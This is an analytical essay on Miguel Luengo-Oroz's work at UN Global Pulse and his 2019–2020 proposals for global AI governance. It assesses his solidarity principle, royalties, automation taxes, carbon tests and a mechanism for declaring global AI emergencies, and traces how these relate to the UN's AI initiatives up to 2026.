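# Miguel Luengo-Oroz on global and UN-led AI governance

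## Luengo-Oroz's work at the UN and the UN's role in AI governance

Miguel Luengo-Oroz is a Spanish data scientist and entrepreneur who served as the first chief data scientist of the United Nations (UN). He spent about a decade at UN Global Pulse, the UN Secretary-General's innovation initiative on data and artificial intelligence (AI), and now runs Spotlab, a company that uses AI to analyse medical images. In 2019 and 2020 he made several proposals for governing AI globally. He argued that solidarity should be a core principle of AI, meaning that people should share its gains and burdens justly and assess its long-term effects before building or deploying it. He also proposed a procedure for declaring a global AI emergency. During the COVID-19 pandemic, he and his co-authors called for data and models that can be shared across borders and suit poorer countries.

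AI governance is the body of laws, standards and institutions through which societies steer how people develop and use AI. Its binding rules come mostly from national governments and the European Union. The UN has 193 member states but little power to compel them on a subject like AI. Each member has one vote in the General Assembly, whose resolutions are recommendations except on the UN's own budget and internal affairs. The UN can convene governments, collect evidence and draft texts that governments may choose to follow. Luengo-Oroz worked at the UN when he made his proposals, which gives them some weight but also makes it easy to mistake his opinions for UN policy.

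### Career and UN Global Pulse

In Perry Hewitt's interview *Pathways to Impact*, Luengo-Oroz described his indirect route to the UN. He took engineering degrees in Spain and France and a master's in cognitive science, then wrote a doctorate on mathematical models of the first thousand cells of a vertebrate embryo. In 2011 he applied to a new UN unit, Global Pulse, and became, he told Hewitt, the first data scientist at any international organisation. The unit grew out of the global financial crisis, when many countries lost years of development progress within weeks or months and the UN could barely track these losses as they happened. Global Pulse was meant to show how people were faring sooner than surveys and official statistics could. Its sources included social media, mobile phone and postal data, according to UN Geneva's *Miguel Luengo-Oroz*.

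The dates of his posts fit together reasonably well. Kostura's *5 Q's for Miguel Luengo-Oroz, Chief Scientist at UN Global Pulse* introduced him as chief data scientist in August 2016, and a profile by the speaker agency Speakers Associates, *Miguel Luengo-Oroz*, dates the post from 2016 to 2022. He was Senior Advisor on Frontier Technologies when he spoke to Hewitt, probably in 2022, since their conversation mentions the war in Ukraine. Either he held the advisory post briefly or the agency counted it as part of the earlier one. He had left the UN by 2023, when the Obama Foundation's biography, *Miguel Luengo-Oroz*, described him as a former UN official and head of Spotlab. He founded Spotlab while still at the UN, in 2018 according to the career directory The Org, a weaker source than the others.

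Global Pulse worked largely as a service to other UN agencies, from its headquarters in New York and labs in Indonesia, Uganda and Finland. During the pandemic, his team helped build a simulation of the world's largest refugee camp, at Cox's Bazar in Bangladesh, to inform health policy there. The partners included the UN refugee agency and the World Health Organization. Another project used AI to count shelters in satellite images. Aid workers usually do this by hand because the count determines how many tons of food to send. The team therefore wanted the algorithm to give the human expert a timely answer rather than get the best score on every measure. In a camp in Jordan, the team's first plan for delivering water failed. The team then worked to get the water suppliers, truck drivers and residents to agree, and a different technical solution succeeded.

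His interest in rules for AI comes partly from this work. Global Pulse wrote guidelines for judging the possible harms of its own data projects, and Luengo-Oroz told Hewitt that some projects should not go ahead if nobody can reduce the risk enough. He also mentioned work on governing new technologies, such as devices that read from and write to the brain, which raise the question of how a person would consent to their use. As an innovation office, Global Pulse could turn down its own projects and advise others on theirs, but it had no authority over what companies or governments built.

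He has also advised on AI policy outside the UN. A 2021 biography for the machine-learning conference AMLD lists him as a former member of the expert group that advised Spain's government on AI strategy. According to The Org, he has also been involved in the Global Partnership on AI, an initiative led by a coalition of mostly like-minded governments. In June 2022 he and four other fellows of Ashoka, an organisation that supports social entrepreneurs, met in Spain for three days and drew up policy ideas on technology, as Ashoka's *Tech for Human Agency Principles* records.

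### Four short texts

Luengo-Oroz makes his case for global AI governance in four texts, about a dozen pages in total. In the earliest, a June 2019 workshop paper titled *Automated Speech Generation from UN General Assembly Statements*, Bullock and Luengo-Oroz (2019) trained a language model to imitate political leaders' speeches and warned how cheap this had become. Joseph Bullock was a researcher at Durham University who also worked at Global Pulse. The paper's acknowledgements list Global Pulse's backers at the time as the governments of Sweden, the Netherlands and Germany, and the Hewlett Foundation, an American charity.

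The central text is Luengo-Oroz's *Solidarity should be a core ethical principle of AI*, a one-page letter to *Nature Machine Intelligence* published online on 18 October 2019. It is the only one of the four texts that he wrote alone. It contains the solidarity principle and, in a single sentence, the idea of a global AI emergency.

He explained both at more length in a *Forbes* interview with Konstanze Frischen, who leads Ashoka's work on technology. Neither the full repost on the site YouMeWe nor *AI, Solidarity and the Future of Humanity*, Ashoka's notice pointing readers to *Forbes*, has a date. The interview dates from 2019 or later, because Luengo-Oroz cites a count of ethics guidelines that researchers published that year. In Ashoka's undated list *Tech and Humanity*, it appears directly below an article on Nigeria's #EndSARS protests of October 2020. If the list puts the newest pieces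 first, which is a guess, the interview dates from 2020 at the latest.

The last text is a three-page comment on AI and COVID-19, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in May 2020. Several of its many authors worked for international organisations and stated that the views were their own and not necessarily those of their employers. The solidarity letter has no such statement, only his Global Pulse address under his name, but it does not present its proposals as UN policy. All four texts are best read as the views of people who worked at or with the UN. The comment and the workshop paper are also joint work, so neither can show what Luengo-Oroz would have written alone.

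### The UN and AI, 2018 to 2026

The UN was already working on AI governance when Luengo-Oroz wrote. In July 2018 Secretary-General António Guterres convened the High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation. The UN uses "digital cooperation" to mean joint work by states, companies and civil society on governing digital technology. Melinda Gates and Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, chaired the panel, whose 20 members served in a personal capacity and could only advise governments. Their June 2019 report, *The Age of Digital Interdependence*, makes recommendations on matters from internet access to human rights. On AI, the panel wanted people to be able to explain the decisions of autonomous systems and be accountable for how they use them, and it held that no machine should make life-and-death decisions. It also argued that talks between governments can coexist with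 processes that include companies and civil society, and it outlined three possible designs for global cooperation without choosing one.

Luengo-Oroz cites *The Age of Digital Interdependence* in the solidarity letter four months later, where he calls for international cooperation in regulating digital technologies. In this instance, the documented influence is that of the UN's panel on him.

Guterres responded to the High-level Panel with the United Nations' *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation* (2020). He saw three gaps in AI governance: developing countries were largely absent from the main forums, more than 160 sets of AI principles existed with no common platform to bring them together, and public authorities lacked the expertise to oversee the technology. He announced that he would appoint an envoy on technology in 2021 and set up an advisory body on AI with members from governments, UN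 agencies, companies, universities and civil society. A Secretary-General can appoint envoys and seek advice on his own initiative, but he cannot oblige states to follow that advice.

The *Roadmap* is also the document that most closely links Luengo-Oroz's office, Global Pulse, to these events. Eight online round tables discussed the High-level Panel's recommendations and contributed to Guterres's text. "Champions" coordinated and led each one. Global Pulse was one of six champions of the round table on AI, with the governments of Finland and France, the UN's education and culture agency UNESCO, the office of a UN special adviser, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies. It also helped lead the round table on digital public goods (software, data or AI models that anyone may use and that serve a public purpose) and took part in the one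 on human rights. With two partners, it led a separate project, the Global Data Access Framework, which aimed to make data easier to share and had more than 70 participants.

The annex to the *Roadmap* lists organisations and no individuals, so it does not show how much of this was Luengo-Oroz's doing. He probably played some part, since he was chief data scientist at the time and AMLD places him on Global Pulse's senior management team a year later. But that is an inference from his job, and it does not show what he argued for or whether anyone took it up.

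Guterres formed the High-level Advisory Body on AI more than three years later, in October 2023, after Luengo-Oroz had left the UN. Its members came from government, business and academia, in both rich countries and the Global South (lower- and middle-income countries, mostly in Africa, Asia and Latin America). Carme Artigas, one of its two chairs, told UN News that the release of the language model GPT-4 had been the "Eureka" moment that showed the need for some kind of global regulation (*The UN's role in setting international rules on AI*).

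The advisory body published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. According to the contents list of the Spanish edition (United Nations' *Gobernanza de la IA en beneficio de la Humanidad*), it proposed an international scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a network for building expertise, a global fund, a framework for data and an AI office within the UN. Like the High-level Panel, the advisory body could only make recommendations. Its members also discussed whether the world needs an international AI agency. They found gaps in representation and coordination, as the *Roadmap* had in 2020, and added a third in implementation. The *Roadmap* had probably identified lasting problems, and four years of discussion had probably done little to solve them.

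Guterres proposed a Global Digital Compact in his 2021 report *Our Common Agenda*. CIDOB (2024), a Barcelona research centre, describes the negotiations and consultations that followed, which covered subjects from internet access to the regulation of AI. Member states adopted the Compact at the UN's Summit of the Future in September 2024. It has more standing than the earlier documents because governments negotiated and agreed the text themselves. In it, they committed to creating a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue. However, the Compact is not a treaty and does not legally bind governments.

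In August 2025 the General Assembly kept that commitment with a resolution that created two bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity. They assess existing research on what AI can do and what harm it may cause, and report every year. They may inform policy but not prescribe it, and they have no power to inspect a company's models. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for states and other parties. It can expose disagreements and perhaps narrow them, but it cannot adopt binding rules.

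Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, took part in the launch of the Global Dialogue in New York on 25 September 2025. The Spanish government's *Pedro Sánchez supports the UN's push for multilateral governance of Artificial Intelligence* (La Moncloa, 2025) slightly overstates the launch's novelty by presenting it as the first time the UN had brought governments, scientists, companies and civil society together in this way. The AI round table of 2020 already included Brazil, Ghana and Malaysia, Makerere University in Uganda, human rights groups, and the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind. The Global Dialogue was new because it was a permanent forum with a mandate from the General Assembly, whereas the round table was a temporary group that advised on a single report.

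The Scientific Panel published its first report on 1 July 2026, and the Global Dialogue held its first meeting in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, almost seven years after the solidarity letter.

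## The 2019 solidarity proposal: sharing AI's gains and assessing harm in advance

Luengo-Oroz opens *Solidarity should be a core ethical principle of AI* by pointing out that 6 of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines mention solidarity, compared with more than 30% of the world's constitutions. He calls this surprising, since he sees solidarity as one of the values at the heart of peaceful societies. He probably reached the principle before he found the statistic, because the count of 84 guidelines only became available in June 2019. That January he had published an article in El País Retina, part of the Spanish newspaper El País, under a title he translates as "The artificial intelligence owes you something". A longer preprint, Luengo-Oroz's *Solidarity should be a core ethical principle of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), came out in September, but he dates its first version to February.

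### Six guidelines out of 84

Three researchers at ETH Zurich, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), made the count in *Artificial Intelligence*. They collected 84 documents from companies, governments and other bodies and sorted the contents under eleven principles. Transparency appeared in the most documents, 73, and solidarity in the fewest. The few documents that mentioned solidarity mostly discussed it in relation to jobs. They called for a strong social safety net, or for redistributing AI's benefits to preserve social cohesion.

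The figure is accurate, but it overstates the neglect. Jobin and colleagues counted a document under solidarity if it used that word or a related term such as "social security" or "cohesion". They put "access and distribution" under justice and fairness, which 68 documents mention, and their section on beneficence, the principle of doing good, covers calls for AI's benefits to reach everyone. A guideline that called for fair shares could therefore be left out of the solidarity count. The 68 also include documents that cover only bias or discrimination, so the number that favoured sharing AI's gains was probably above 6 and well below 68. The comparison with constitutions is weaker still, because by the same figure most constitutions do not mention solidarity either.

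The guidelines' origins are more troubling for his argument about humanity as a whole. The United States and the United Kingdom issued more than a third of them, and no African or South American country had issued one of its own.

Later work gives some support to Luengo-Oroz's view that AI ethics frameworks represent solidarity poorly, though less than it first appears to. *A Framework for Ethical AI at the United Nations* (2021) lists solidarity under beneficence rather than as a separate principle. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) pooled earlier reviews of guidelines and added solidarity on the grounds that none of them explicitly mentioned it. That is too strong, because one of those reviews, by Jobin and colleagues, does mention it, but the claim may hold for the principles on which each review found agreement. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025)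 also reports that solidarity is poorly represented, but it cites Luengo-Oroz's letter for this, so it is not independent evidence.

Luengo-Oroz uses the first part of his definition, sharing, to justify royalties, taxes, freely released models and international help in an AI emergency. These policies are all meant to spread productivity gains and keep AI from increasing inequality. He bases his proposals for carbon assessments and bans on the second part, assessing harm in advance.

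### Why "trustworthy" AI was not enough for him

Most guidelines of the time aimed at "trustworthy" AI, meaning transparent, reliable, unbiased, accountable and safe. Luengo-Oroz told Frischen that this is necessary but amounts to technology working as it should. (YouMeWe's copy of the interview misattributes this first answer to Frischen.) He compared AI with genetic engineering. Everyone wants genetic engineering to work properly, but that does not make it acceptable to combine pieces of genomes into chimeras, organisms that mix species.

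In the preprint's other examples, a trustworthy system could aim a weapon that kills civilians, automate the jobs of millions of people, or predict a deadly cancer and so give a health insurer grounds to refuse cover. The insurance case is probably the clearest, because the prediction is correct and a full explanation of it would not help the patient.

One objection is that an insurance law would solve that problem without a new AI principle. Luengo-Oroz could accept this, since he wanted rules written for each sector. Another is that he describes the rival view too narrowly. Many guidelines already covered more than whether AI works properly, with 60 of the 84 telling developers to avoid harm and 41 telling them to do good. In the preprint he concedes that the principles proposed for the EU were probably the most humanistic so far, but argues that AI could satisfy all of them and still do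 damage in the long run.

Here Luengo-Oroz borrows from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that AI will create a class of people whom the economy no longer needs. With enough data on any human action, a company can train a model to perform it almost for free. Where one company dominates each market, its owners keep the gains, and the people who used to do the work have nothing left to bargain with. Each product may be fair, safe and well explained, so checking them one at a time would miss the harm, which comes from all of them together. This argument is better than the one about chimeras, and it is why he asked for "humanity-centric" AI, judged by its effects on humanity as a whole and not only on the individual user.

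### Royalties

His most specific proposal is to pay people each time someone uses a model trained on their data or work. He took the idea from music, where artists earn money whenever somebody plays their song. Doctors who taught a model to recognise a disease would be paid for every diagnosis. People whose writing trained a text generator would be paid for every article it wrote, and here he cites his El País Retina piece. In the interview, he also included the patients whose data the doctors used, and asked what would change if data belonged to its contributors rather than the company.

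Two examples with invented numbers show how this might work. Suppose 1,000 doctors train a diagnostic model, hospitals use it for a million diagnoses, and each diagnosis carries a royalty of $0.10. The royalties would total $100,000, or $100 per doctor. If half of that went to 50,000 patients, each doctor would get $50 and each patient $1. Similarly, if the makers of language models set aside $1 billion for 100 million people whose writing they used, each writer would get $10.

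The doctors' case is at least workable, because the hospital knows who labelled the images and can split the money equally. With a language model, nobody can say exactly whose writing produced a given sentence. Training adjusts the same parameters in response to billions of passages, so an output reflects many of them slightly. Researchers can estimate the influence of particular texts, but the estimates are rough and take a lot of computation. The comparison with music fails here because a song on the radio is one identifiable recording. A fund could skip the tracing and pay people by the amount of text they contributed, but that would encourage them to produce filler.

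Collecting and distributing the money would also be difficult. Someone would have to find 100 million writers in nearly every country and send each of them $10, and the fee for a small international transfer can use up much of that. Musicians rely on national collecting societies that have agreements with one another, but no such network exists for training data. Luengo-Oroz also wanted developers to release models openly as digital public goods. Nobody can easily count how often people run a model on their own computers, and a free model may bring in no revenue to share. He does not explain how the two proposals would work together.

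Economists have given another reason to pay users for their data. According to a Spanish summary of *Should We Treat Data as Labor?*, not paying them could slow AI's contribution to productivity, because AI depends on their data. The argument applies where a payment is large enough to change what people do. A radiologist might label scans more carefully for a substantial fee, but hardly anyone would write better for $10.

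The first part of Luengo-Oroz's definition of solidarity is "equal and just" sharing. Even a perfectly run royalty scheme would not achieve this, because it pays people for what they contributed rather than equally or according to need. The doctors in his example are already well paid, while someone who lost a job to automation and never supplied any useful data would get nothing.

### Taxes on robots and automation

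Taxes avoid several of these problems, and Luengo-Oroz mentions them as the public counterpart to royalties. A government can tax a company that profits from a model without knowing whose data trained the model, and it can spend the money on whoever needs it most. He went further in the interview than in the letter, saying that if a few corporations extract everyone's data and keep the gain, "we'll need to tax the use of AI".

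In Spain, wages made up 49% of disposable national income in 2023, and social security contributions brought in about €203 billion in 2024, or 12.8% of GDP (Fuenmayor, 2025). If machines replace employees, the state loses income tax and contributions just as more people need support. Fuenmayor proposes a tax on robots to replace the lost revenue and fund a basic income.

It is hard to say what such a tax should apply to. Robot arms are easy to count, but a hospital that buys diagnostic software may dismiss staff, or it may keep them all and see more patients. Taxing the software in both cases would discourage the second outcome, which is the kind of gain Luengo-Oroz wants to spread. A bigger gap, for a principle meant to cover all of humanity, is how to share the money across borders. A tax collected in the United States goes to the US Treasury, even if the model was trained on the work of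 Kenyan writers and displaced workers in the Philippines. The UN cannot tax companies, so sharing across countries would need a treaty or voluntary transfers, and he proposes neither.

### What has happened to redistribution since 2019

Luengo-Oroz told Frischen that change would come in three overlapping stages. Citizens would first realise that companies take their data for free and sell it. New firms, including social enterprises, would then win customers by sharing their gains with the people who helped to create their AI, and the big companies would follow. Finally, this would push governments to regulate, with separate rules for sectors such as healthcare, marketing, energy and self-driving cars. He also expected talented engineers to put pressure on the industry from inside by choosing employers whose values they shared.

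The first stage has partly happened. Dans (2023), in *Entrenando al algoritmo*, reported that several thousand authors and artists had signed a letter asking OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies to stop training on their work without permission or payment, and that others had gone to court. But these were mostly people defending their professions, not citizens in general.

After the proposal, litigation was more common than competition between firms to be generous. In June 2025 two judges in California found that AI companies' training was fair use, the US doctrine that allows some copying without permission, although one of them said such copying will often be illegal. In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on a competitor's case summaries. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, November 2026) explains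 that the court distinguished that tool from generative AI, leaving open whether training generative AI is fair use. Authors and news publishers were still suing OpenAI and Microsoft in November, according to *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Authors Alliance, November 2026).

The largest payment so far is Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors, which The Rio Times reports received final approval in July 2026. It covers roughly half a million books, or about $3,000 per book before legal fees. That is far more than the $10 in the illustration above, but it is a one-time payment, not a royalty that grows as people use the models. The claims concerned pirated copies rather than training itself, and the size of the sum reflects the high damages US law sets for infringement, not a measurement of what each book added to the model. The settlement shows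 that a company can pay a large group of authors when a court case forces it to. It does little for the doctors and patients in Luengo-Oroz's main example, since a patient normally has no copyright in a scan of their own lungs. Paying them for each use would require contracts or a new legal right in data.

Automation taxes have progressed even less. *¿Llegara la IA a pagar impuestos* (Pérez-Barco, June 2026) described them as the subject of an ongoing debate that Bill Gates had revived by warning that countries may have to change their tax systems within five years.

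Little of Luengo-Oroz's own later record concerns redistribution. The 2022 meeting in Spain that he attended with other Ashoka fellows produced ideas for taxing the political polarisation that platforms cause and for making "dirty" data centres too expensive to run. The white papers described in Ashoka's *Data Economy Lab*, which cover taxes on data centres and on the sale of personal data, credit other organisations, not him. These taxes also have a different purpose from the 2019 proposal. Ashoka compares the polarisation tax to the tax on cigarettes, which is meant to reduce smoking, and a tax of this kind raises less money to share as it succeeds. Speakers Associates currently offers him as a speaker on responsible AI, regulation and healthcare, with no mention of royalties or automation taxes, but the agency chose those words, so the omission is only weak evidence that he has lost interest.

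### Assessing harm before deployment

Under the second half of the definition, developers and governments should consider the consequences before they act. Luengo-Oroz's main example is carbon emissions. He asks whether it is reasonable to emit tons of CO2 to teach a machine to tell cats from dogs, and suggests a rule that a model's expected benefits should at least outweigh its carbon footprint. A cat-and-dog classifier is a poor example because it takes very little computing. The research he cites was about language models, which take far more. In the interview he improved the rule by counting the emissions from running a model as well as from creating it.

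The rule needs a common unit for emissions and benefits. Suppose that training a model emits 10,000 tons of CO2 and each ton does $100 of damage. The damage is $1 million, so a company that expects $50 million in revenue would pass easily. If revenue counts as a benefit, the test would stop almost nothing. Excluding revenue would make it stricter, but somebody would then have to decide which uses of AI are worthwhile, and Luengo-Oroz does not say who.

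No major jurisdiction applies such a test in 2026. The EU's AI Act requires most makers of general-purpose models to document how much energy their models use, but not to show that the benefits exceed the emissions. In *The Earth alignment principle for artificial intelligence*, Gaffney, Carrero-Martinez and colleagues propose a similar idea as a general principle, that AI's development and deployment should serve the stability of the planet. The AI Now Institute's *Tax, Subsidies, and Incentives* makes the more practical suggestion that local governments tax all the electricity data centres use and raise the rate during energy emergencies such as heatwaves. Such a tax would not require anyone to judge a model's worth in advance.

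Luengo-Oroz wanted bans on other technologies, and he called for an international agreement on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack people without a human decision. In 2023 Guterres asked states to conclude a treaty by 2026, but none is in force. The main talks take place in Geneva under a convention whose members decide by consensus, so a single military power can hold up a text.

He also raised the possibility of pre-emptive bans, for example on facial recognition, that would last until the effects on society and the need for regulation are clear. The EU has come closest to this. Since February 2025, its AI Act has prohibited companies from scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases, and police from using live facial recognition in public places except for listed purposes such as finding a missing person. But police had already been using the technology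 for years, so the ban was not pre-emptive, and it covers only some uses.

Weighing a technology's carbon emissions against its benefits requires estimates of both, whereas banning it until more is known is for cases where nobody has good estimates. Luengo-Oroz told Frischen that developers should take a precautionary approach "if needed", but didn't say when it is needed. One sensible test would be whether people can undo the damage. A company can withdraw a biased diagnostic model, at some cost, but a state that has built a database of its citizens' faces is unlikely to delete it.

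### Is solidarity something that engineers can build in?

Scholars of ethics in design, who study how engineers can consider values while building a system, make the more basic objection that solidarity is something people do together. It requires a group whose members share some tie, know that they share it and can expect help in return. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* similarly defines it as a willingness to act with others with whom one has a special bond through shared identity or a common cause. Software has no such bonds. Its designers can hardly identify the group either, because a model built for one hospital may end up in fifty countries, where the people it affects have never heard of the designers and owe them nothing. On this account, solidarity works better as a perspective that prompts designers to ask who gains from a system, who carries the risk and whether the weakest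 are worse off.

Luengo-Oroz's definition avoids much of this. He defines solidarity as a result, the just sharing of gains and burdens, and most of his instruments are laws and institutions that work regardless of how engineers feel about one another. A national health service likewise pools risk among millions of strangers. He knew that others used "solidarity" differently, and he mentions the Montreal Declaration, a Canadian set of principles under which AI should be compatible with maintaining bonds of solidarity among people.

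But the bond he leaves out is part of why people in a welfare state accept high taxes. They regard the recipients as fellow citizens who would do the same for them. Luengo-Oroz wants sharing among all of humanity, where that feeling is much weaker, and he gives no reason why voters in a rich country would agree to pay. Without the bond, the first half of his principle is hard to distinguish from distributive justice, the fair division of benefits and burdens, which many guidelines already included in some form.

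The second half of the proposal, assessing harm in advance, looks like a separate principle, precaution, which Jobin and colleagues classified under avoiding harm. Either half can exist without the other, since a company could pay generous royalties on a dangerous model, or assess a model carefully and keep all the profit. Luengo-Oroz connects them in the preprint by saying that the assessment is meant to ensure that "no groups of humans become irrelevant". Assessment is then a way of catching unfair outcomes before they happen. That fits automation well, but not carbon emissions or autonomous weapons, which would be harmful even if everyone bore the harm equally. He seems to have noticed this problem himself. In the letter he had placed the carbon test under solidarity, but he told Frischen that sustainability should be a core principle alongside solidarity.

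Solidarity here is more accurately described as two principles, sharing AI's gains and assessing its harms in advance. Both come from concern for people who have no say in how companies build AI, including those not yet born. The distinction matters because the principles sometimes conflict. Delaying a diagnostic model until its long-term effects are clear also keeps it from patients in places with no specialist, who are among the people Luengo-Oroz most wants to share in the gains.

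## The proposal for declaring global AI emergencies

Assessing AI systems before deployment will not catch every harm, and Luengo-Oroz also wanted countries to help one another once an AI crisis began. He wrote most vividly about the danger of fake political content that almost anyone could make. Four months before his letter appeared, he and Bullock had tested how cheaply a computer could write such material.

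### The fake-speech experiment

Bullock and Luengo-Oroz started with a small language model already trained on Wikipedia articles. They trained it further on 7,507 speeches that political leaders gave at the UN General Assembly between 1970 and 2015, split into 283,593 paragraphs. The training took under 13 hours on rented processors and cost as little as $7.80. To get a passage, they typed the start of a sentence and let the model continue for 50 to 100 words. On subjects that leaders often discuss, such as disarmament, about 90% of the passages were coherent. Inflammatory speech took several attempts, and about 60% of the results were acceptable. Vacarelu (2019) puts that second figure at around half in Global Pulse's own account, *New Study Shows How AI Can Generate Fake UN Speeches*.

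The two researchers judged the quality themselves and left it to later work to measure how much editing a passage needs before readers cannot tell it from a real speech. Their printed samples are also less impressive than the percentages. In one, the Soviet Union signs the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. Most of the hatred in another came from its opening words, "Refugees are terrorists", which the researchers supplied as the prompt. Within a sentence, the model returned to diplomacy and humanitarian duty.

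The finding about cost is better supported. They expected that within months others would copy and release GPT-2, a stronger text generator that OpenAI was withholding for fear of misuse. OpenAI released the full model itself that November.

They recommended that researchers and policymakers study how text generators affect human rights in particular settings, build tools to monitor AI-generated content, prepare countermeasures and plans for critical situations, and form alliances between governments, civil society, international organisations and technology companies. The emergency proposal builds on the recommendations for planning and alliances.

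### A declaration modelled on health emergencies

In *Solidarity should be a core ethical principle of AI*, Luengo-Oroz suggests preparing for "the declaration of global AI emergencies", after which the international community would offer its support. He compares this to declaring a global health emergency or investigating human rights violations. His example is a country with a history of genocide where, on election day, thousands of deepfakes (realistic but fake videos made with AI) show ethnic violence.

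In the interview with Frischen, he added another case, in which someone finds a bias in an AI model that hospitals everywhere use to analyse X-rays, and all of them have to withdraw it. He presented this as less dramatic and did not call it an emergency, but he said the mechanisms for cooperating on it did not exist.

Luengo-Oroz also used stronger language in the interview than in the letter. In the letter, other countries "offer" support, which a government can decline. In YouMeWe's copy of the interview, he says the videos may cross red lines on human rights and the international community "needs to act". He does not say whether he meant action without the government's permission, and much of the argument about sovereignty depends on this.

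He took the health procedure in the International Health Regulations as his model. The regulations bind 196 countries and require each government to have a contact point that the World Health Organization (WHO) can reach at any hour (Dolea, 2023). The government asks whether an outbreak is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread abroad and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If the answer to at least two of these questions is yes, it must notify WHO. For a few diseases, such as smallpox, it must report even a single case. WHO can also follow up reports from other sources and ask the government to confirm them.

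A committee of outside experts advises WHO's Director-General, who decides whether to declare an emergency. According to WHO's *Emergencies* (2019), to qualify, an event must be extraordinary, put other states at risk through the spread of disease and potentially require a coordinated international response.

The Director-General can then issue temporary recommendations, for example on travel. These expire after three months, and ASIL Insights (2024) describes them as measures for states to consider and implement. WHO cannot fine a government for ignoring them or send in a team against its will. A declaration helps mainly by drawing attention, money and expertise to an outbreak, and it relies on existing laboratories and health ministries.

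### Deepfakes on election day

If AI emergencies worked the same way, the country's government would report the videos. But the government might have made them, or might expect to gain from them. Social media companies and local journalists would probably notice the videos first, so the system would have to accept reports from them. Gomez and Machado make the related point in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* that a trigger is useful only if it is clear who holds the data needed to detect the event.

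Someone would next have to decide whether the videos amount to an emergency. Luengo-Oroz mentions "thousands" of them, but ten videos watched by five million people could be more dangerous than thousands that hardly anyone sees. The advisers would need to tell fake footage from real and know the country well enough to judge whether a video could start killings. WHO's test would also cause a problem, because violence inside one country may pose little risk to others.

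Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) give a much more exact trigger in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. They drew up eight criteria and applied them to ten cases, of which five warranted international coordination, two an alert and three no international response. One criterion is whether countries must work together to contain the incident. The election videos would meet it, since the platforms carrying them are mostly foreign companies. However, full escalation also requires that severe harm has already happened, except for a few triggers such as AI assistance with biological or chemical weapons. Incitement is not one of these exceptions, so the videos would probably rate only an alert until the killing began, by which time an emergency declaration would have lost most of its value.

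In one of the ten cases, the chatbot Grok generated sexualised deepfake images of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. Gomez and colleagues considered each image too minor to escalate and escalated the case only after grouping the images. Even then, they acknowledge, the harm did not reach "severe" in any single category on their numerical scale. They decided to escalate partly on judgement, and officials on election day would have to make a similar judgement in hours.

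Luengo-Oroz does not name the body that would make the declaration. The UN Secretary-General could make a public statement within an hour but could not order anyone to act. The Security Council can bind states, but any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution. WHO has experts on disease but not on incitement.

WHO recently showed how quickly its own procedure can work. On 17 May 2026, the Director-General declared an emergency over an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda after consulting both countries, according to WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). In a briefing published by WHO (2026), he told reporters that no Director-General had done so before convening the expert committee. WHO published temporary recommendations on 22 May in *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). Five days is fast for an epidemic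 but much longer than an election day, when polling stations often close after about 12 hours.

It is also unclear what a declaration would allow anyone to do. Other countries could help check the footage and give local broadcasters a reliable statement to read out. They could ask platforms to slow the videos' spread, but the platforms could refuse unless a national law required them to comply. WHO's procedure is a poor guide here because it addresses governments, not companies.

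### A biased X-ray model

Regulators already have more ways to handle this case than Luengo-Oroz acknowledged. In most rich countries, software that diagnoses disease from X-rays is regulated as a medical device. Its maker has to report serious faults, and a national regulator can order it off the market. Regulators also warn one another, and WHO issues alerts about dangerous medical products. This system is weaker in countries with few regulators and for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. If hospitals have built such a model into their own systems, nobody has a complete list of users to warn. This is a difficulty for his proposal, since he also wanted developers to release models openly.

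The problem would be hard to detect with an emergency procedure, because a bias doesn't break out on a particular date. Gomez and colleagues discuss harms that continue at a low level across large populations, and suggest escalating when the rate of harm changes abnormally, much as banks monitor losses from fraud. But if the model was already biased when hospitals first installed it, the resulting harm would be part of the normal rate. To find the bias, someone would have to compare the model's errors between groups of patients.

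Withdrawing the model is also not always the right response. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20,000 of the X-rays hospitals run through the model each month show tuberculosis, half in men and half in women. The model misses 5% of the men's cases (500) and 15% of the women's (1,500), so the bias accounts for 1,000 missed cases. If half of the patients with tuberculosis attend hospitals with no radiologist, withdrawing the model everywhere would leave 10,000 cases with nobody to read the scan, far more than the bias affects. Those hospitals would do better to keep the model for now and give women a second test, while hospitals with radiologists stop using it.

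Luengo-Oroz was right that the response would be complex and need coordination, but rolling the model back everywhere could do more harm than good. Hospitals in this case would need prompt warnings and advice suited to each of them, which WHO could probably provide without anyone declaring an AI emergency.

### Sovereignty and censorship

Many governments would see a foreign declaration about their election as interference, and the UN Charter generally bars the UN from intervening in domestic affairs. Luengo-Oroz could reply that an offer of help does not override a government's authority. A government that has lost control of the situation might welcome the offer. That answers the objection if the government is a victim of the videos, but not if it is behind them.

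His other comparison, with human rights investigations, suits that second situation better, because UN investigators can start work without the government's consent. Myanmar refused entry to a UN fact-finding mission, but the mission gathered evidence abroad and in 2018 criticised Facebook's slow response to hate speech in Myanmar. Such investigations can help hold people responsible, but they can hardly stop violence while it is happening. The mission reported a year after the worst killings of the Rohingya minority.

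Censorship is a more serious worry. A government that is losing an election could dismiss real footage of its police beating voters as a deepfake, then use the emergency to justify shutting down the internet. Honest officials would make mistakes too. Suppose 2,000 fake and 10,000 real videos of violence are circulating, and detection software catches 95% of the fakes but wrongly flags 5% of the real ones. Platforms that relied on it would remove 1,900 fakes and 500 real videos, and some of those real videos might be the only evidence of a crime.

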